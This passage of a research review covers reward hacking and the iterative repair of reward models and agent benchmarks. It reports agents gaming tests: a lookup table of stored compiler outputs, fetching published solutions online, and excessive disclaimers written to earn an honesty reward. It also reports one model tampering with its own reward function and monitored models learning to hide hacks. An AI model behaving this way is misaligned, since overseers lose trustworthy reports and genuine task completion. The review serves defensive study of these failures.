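A permanent patch avoids both problems. The designer raises the penalty to the highest exploit rate she has seen and never lowers it. She sees exploitation once, sets the penalty to 1, and the agent works honestly from then on. A penalty of 1 is enough at any success rate, because $2q - 1$ can't exceed 1. The patch works because she keeps the penalty even when her latest data no longer seem to justify it. It is not a stable point, since refitting on those data would remove the penalty.

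Real patches are harder to get right. The designer has to recognize the exploit, and her penalty must not apply to legitimate behavior that resembles it, such as a car stopping on the ramp to avoid a collision. The agent may also switch to an exploit that the patch doesn't cover.

Forgetting is unusually easy in the penalty example because the penalty depends only on how often the exploit occurs. A reward model trained on comparisons can instead learn that an answer that uses the exploit is worse than an honest one, which remains true after the agent stops exploiting. Developers who keep old comparisons when they retrain therefore keep some of the evidence a permanent patch would need.

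## What has happened when proxies were refitted against an optimizer?

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on repeatedly refitting reward models. In each of four rounds, they retrained a reward model and then trained a language model against it. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds helped, and reward hacking became less severe over the rounds but never disappeared.

### Four rounds with a learned proxy

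The agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the proxies were reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and supplied the true reward. In each round, the agent wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model picked the better answer in each pair. A new proxy learned from those choices, and the agent then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for every version of the experiment except one, which used four.

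They varied three parts of the loop:

- **The data.** Each new proxy learned from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of fixed size drawn from every round.
- **The proxy.** The agent trained on the newest proxy or on a combination of all the proxies so far.
- **The starting agent.** Each round began with the original agent, with the agent from the end of the previous round, or with a blend.

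When the proxy was trained on pooled data and the agent started fresh each round, the gap between proxy and true reward narrowed over the rounds. For most versions, the gains leveled off after about three rounds. The improvement was clearest in agents that had moved far from the original policy. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, fresh agents still had a positive true reward at that distance, regardless of the proxy's training data.

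Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled proxy had been trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000. The first-round proxy also fell below the data threshold that Gao and colleagues found, although the two setups differ. But quantity can't explain everything, because a fourth-round proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first-round proxy. Comparisons of the agent's recent answers were more useful than comparisons of its original ones.

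Combining the proxies themselves helped less. With the smaller reward models, averaging the proxies' rewards or parameters did about as well as using the newest proxy alone. With the larger models, by the fourth round, using the average or the lowest reward from all the proxies came close to the results of pooling the data.

Agents that continued directly from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the agent's answers, which leaves few different answers to select from during training. Blending the previous agent with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

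Carrying the agent over breaks an assumption of the convergence proofs, and it also caused a practical problem in this experiment. Correcting the proxy was not enough to correct an agent that had already learned to exploit the previous proxy.

The results do not establish whether the loop is a contraction, because the sensitivity is unknown. The agent also stayed the same size throughout, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an agent gains a new ability between refits. The leveling-off may mean that the loop was approaching a stable point, or that the small reward models had reached the limit of what they could learn.

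Averaging over seeds could also hide a cycle, since the average would be flat if half the runs hacked in odd rounds and half in even rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and true rewards and found a further problem that average rewards hide. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the agent had moved well beyond the answers the proxy was trained on.

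### Frozen and updated proxies

Earlier experiments showed the danger of never refitting the proxy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on rewards predicted from people's comparisons of short video clips. When they gathered all the comparisons before training instead of during it, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

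In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward predictors that had finished training alongside one agent, then trained new agents on them. In several games the new agents earned high predicted rewards but poor game scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent kept moving toward a key without picking it up. A proxy that has finished training alongside one agent can therefore still fail with another. The original agent's behavior had shaped the training data, so the predictor had never been trained to rule out exploits that this agent did not try.

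The same contrast appears in video generation. In *CoRe* (2026), a generator trained against a fixed reward model earned rising rewards while its image quality declined. The paper's remedy is to keep refitting the reward model on the generator's current output.

Designers can also add corrections to a learned proxy without retraining it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read an agent's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results. The advantage remained after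 they retrained the reward model on the discovered habits, which suggests one more refit did not remove the need for ongoing correction.

### When one exploit replaces another

For coding agents, the proxy is usually a set of automated tests, and the environment determines what the agent can do to pass them. Refitting means finding and closing a loophole. The fix normally stays in place, like the permanent patch described earlier, but it can still fail because the agent switches to another exploit.

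Suppose honest work earns a proxy reward of 1, and three exploits, A, B and C, earn 3, 2 and 1.5. The agent always takes the best-paid option, and the designer closes whichever exploit she sees:

| Exploits still open | What the agent does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Exploit A | 3 | 0 |
| B and C | Exploit B | 2 | 0 |
| C | Exploit C | 1.5 | 0 |
| None | Honest work | 1 | 1 |

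The first two repairs work as intended, but the agent hacks as often as before. Only the third repair changes the true reward, and it does so all at once. A designer who judged the loop by its hacking rate might give up one repair too early. She also can't know how many exploits remain, and a more capable agent may be able to use a fourth exploit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, where they used a coding agent to attack and repair ten benchmarks for AI agents. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But the attacker found new ones when it searched again, and only four of the benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks.

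Those four were better designed and separated the agent more strongly from the program that scores it. Their share of hackable tasks fell in each of three rounds, from near 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks reached zero. Where the agent and the scoring program shared a process, repairs to the code were easy to bypass. Convergence may therefore depend less on the number of repair rounds than on whether the original design limits what the agent can access.

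Similarly, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that closing one route to a hack "often displaced the hack rather than removing it". During the training of Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model that works as a team of up to nine agents, they audited its 147 training environments every one to three days. They merged 305 fixes, some for hacks and others for broken tasks or faulty grading.

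In one set of coding tasks, agents could initially find the published solution in the project's stored history. After the developers removed it, 24 of 66 rollouts in one audit fetched the project or its solution from the internet instead. Those rollouts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A gap that large creates strong training pressure toward the new exploit.

Another environment asked agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. To catch agents that merely stored the right outputs, the developers tested each compiler on superficially altered copies of the sample programs. One agent built a table of stored outputs that ignored the alterations. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues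 conclude that lasting repairs must enforce the property the designer cares about, for instance by testing each attempt on newly written programs. They do not report how the hacking rate changed from audit to audit, so their account is good evidence of displacement but cannot show whether hacking fell overall.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a single round of tightening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a measurable loss in task success. This doesn't show whether agents would find other exploits with further training.

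### Repairs against stronger agents

Benchmark repairs have to hold against later, more capable agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by repairing benchmarks with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and attacking the repaired versions with stronger models. One copy of the weaker model looks for an exploit and another repairs the tests. A third step checks that honest solutions still pass, because a repair that rejected every solution would also stop every hack.

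On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero and by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to zero. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 17% of attacks, down from 39%. This may be because all KernelBench tasks share one scoring program, so a repair discovered on one task protects the rest, whereas Terminal Bench tasks need separate tests. On KernelBench, however, the system also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that its reference solution happened not to use.

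Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, extended the method and tried it against newer models. They first moved the tests to a separate environment that the agent could not modify, then ran repeated rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, stronger models succeeded in the following shares of attacks:

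| Attacker | Cannot read the tests: before | After | Can read the tests: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

The repairs helped against every attacker, but attackers that could read the tests still succeeded about half the time. Agents in training normally can't read the tests, so the left half of the table is closer to ordinary conditions. The right half indicates how many exploits remain for an agent better at guessing how the tests work.

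With repeated repairs, Claude Opus 5's attack success rate fell at every measured stage of the loop when it could read the tests. Zeng and colleagues also tried a single repair against up to 15 successful attacks per task. That left the rate at 83.3% with the same checks for honest solutions. Without the checks, the rate fell to 72.5%, but the repaired tests accepted fewer honest attempts. A single repair can't respond to exploits that the model turns to only after the first ones are closed.

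The loop ends when the weaker attacker finds no further exploit or when it runs out of rounds. It can stop while a stronger agent would still find an exploit, so its result may be stable at one level of ability but not at the next. These experiments also instructed models to cheat. That made the test harsher than ordinary use because the attackers tried to hack from the start, but milder because no training rewarded them for the hacks that worked.

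### Keeping up during training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same kind of search before a large training run. A separate agent attacked the training environments, and the developers repaired the weaknesses it found. Later searches repeatedly exposed more, and the developers continued until the agent found none. Because the models might still discover exploits that the search had missed, the developers also audited rollouts throughout training and set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts for both models.

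That is the most encouraging figure from large-scale training, but it includes only the hacks that the developers detected. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, a rate of 2% would mean about 500 hacks per step. The developers also trained the models on examples of corrected cheating, so we can't credit the low rate to the repairs alone.

Removing the reward for detected hacks is risky because it may lead a model to hide them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise warns that a policy and its evaluator may settle on a hidden form of hacking if developers update them together. A falling rate of detected hacks could therefore mean that refitting has worked or that the remaining hacks have become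 harder to detect.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest account of repairs falling behind the optimizer. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before continuing. Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that restoring the earlier version was sensible, because changing the proxy alone may not undo what an agent has learned.

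By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and people had to review each one that its automated system flagged. Anthropic wrote in the post that "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Deng and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that hacks and loopholes can outpace repair. But Anthropic attributed this to the volume of new environments and the limits of review, and did not claim that the models had begun to find exploits faster.

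Even if agents never find a second exploit in a repaired environment, flawed environments can accumulate faster than reviewers can fix them. For example, if developers add 100 environments a week, 10 of them flawed, and reviewers can fix 8, the backlog grows by 2 a week.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged problems, including hacks and broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned those environments to training only after repairing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't give hacking rates from before and after the freeze, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

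The missed flaws may affect a model's behavior well beyond the tasks that contain them. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were hackable. In later tests, the model attacked simulated outside companies and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic fell behind in refitting its proxies for a time and had to stop adding environments so it could catch up. Such a pause helps clear a backlog, but it doesn't stop agents from learning to exploit environments that used to be safe. In a later assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.
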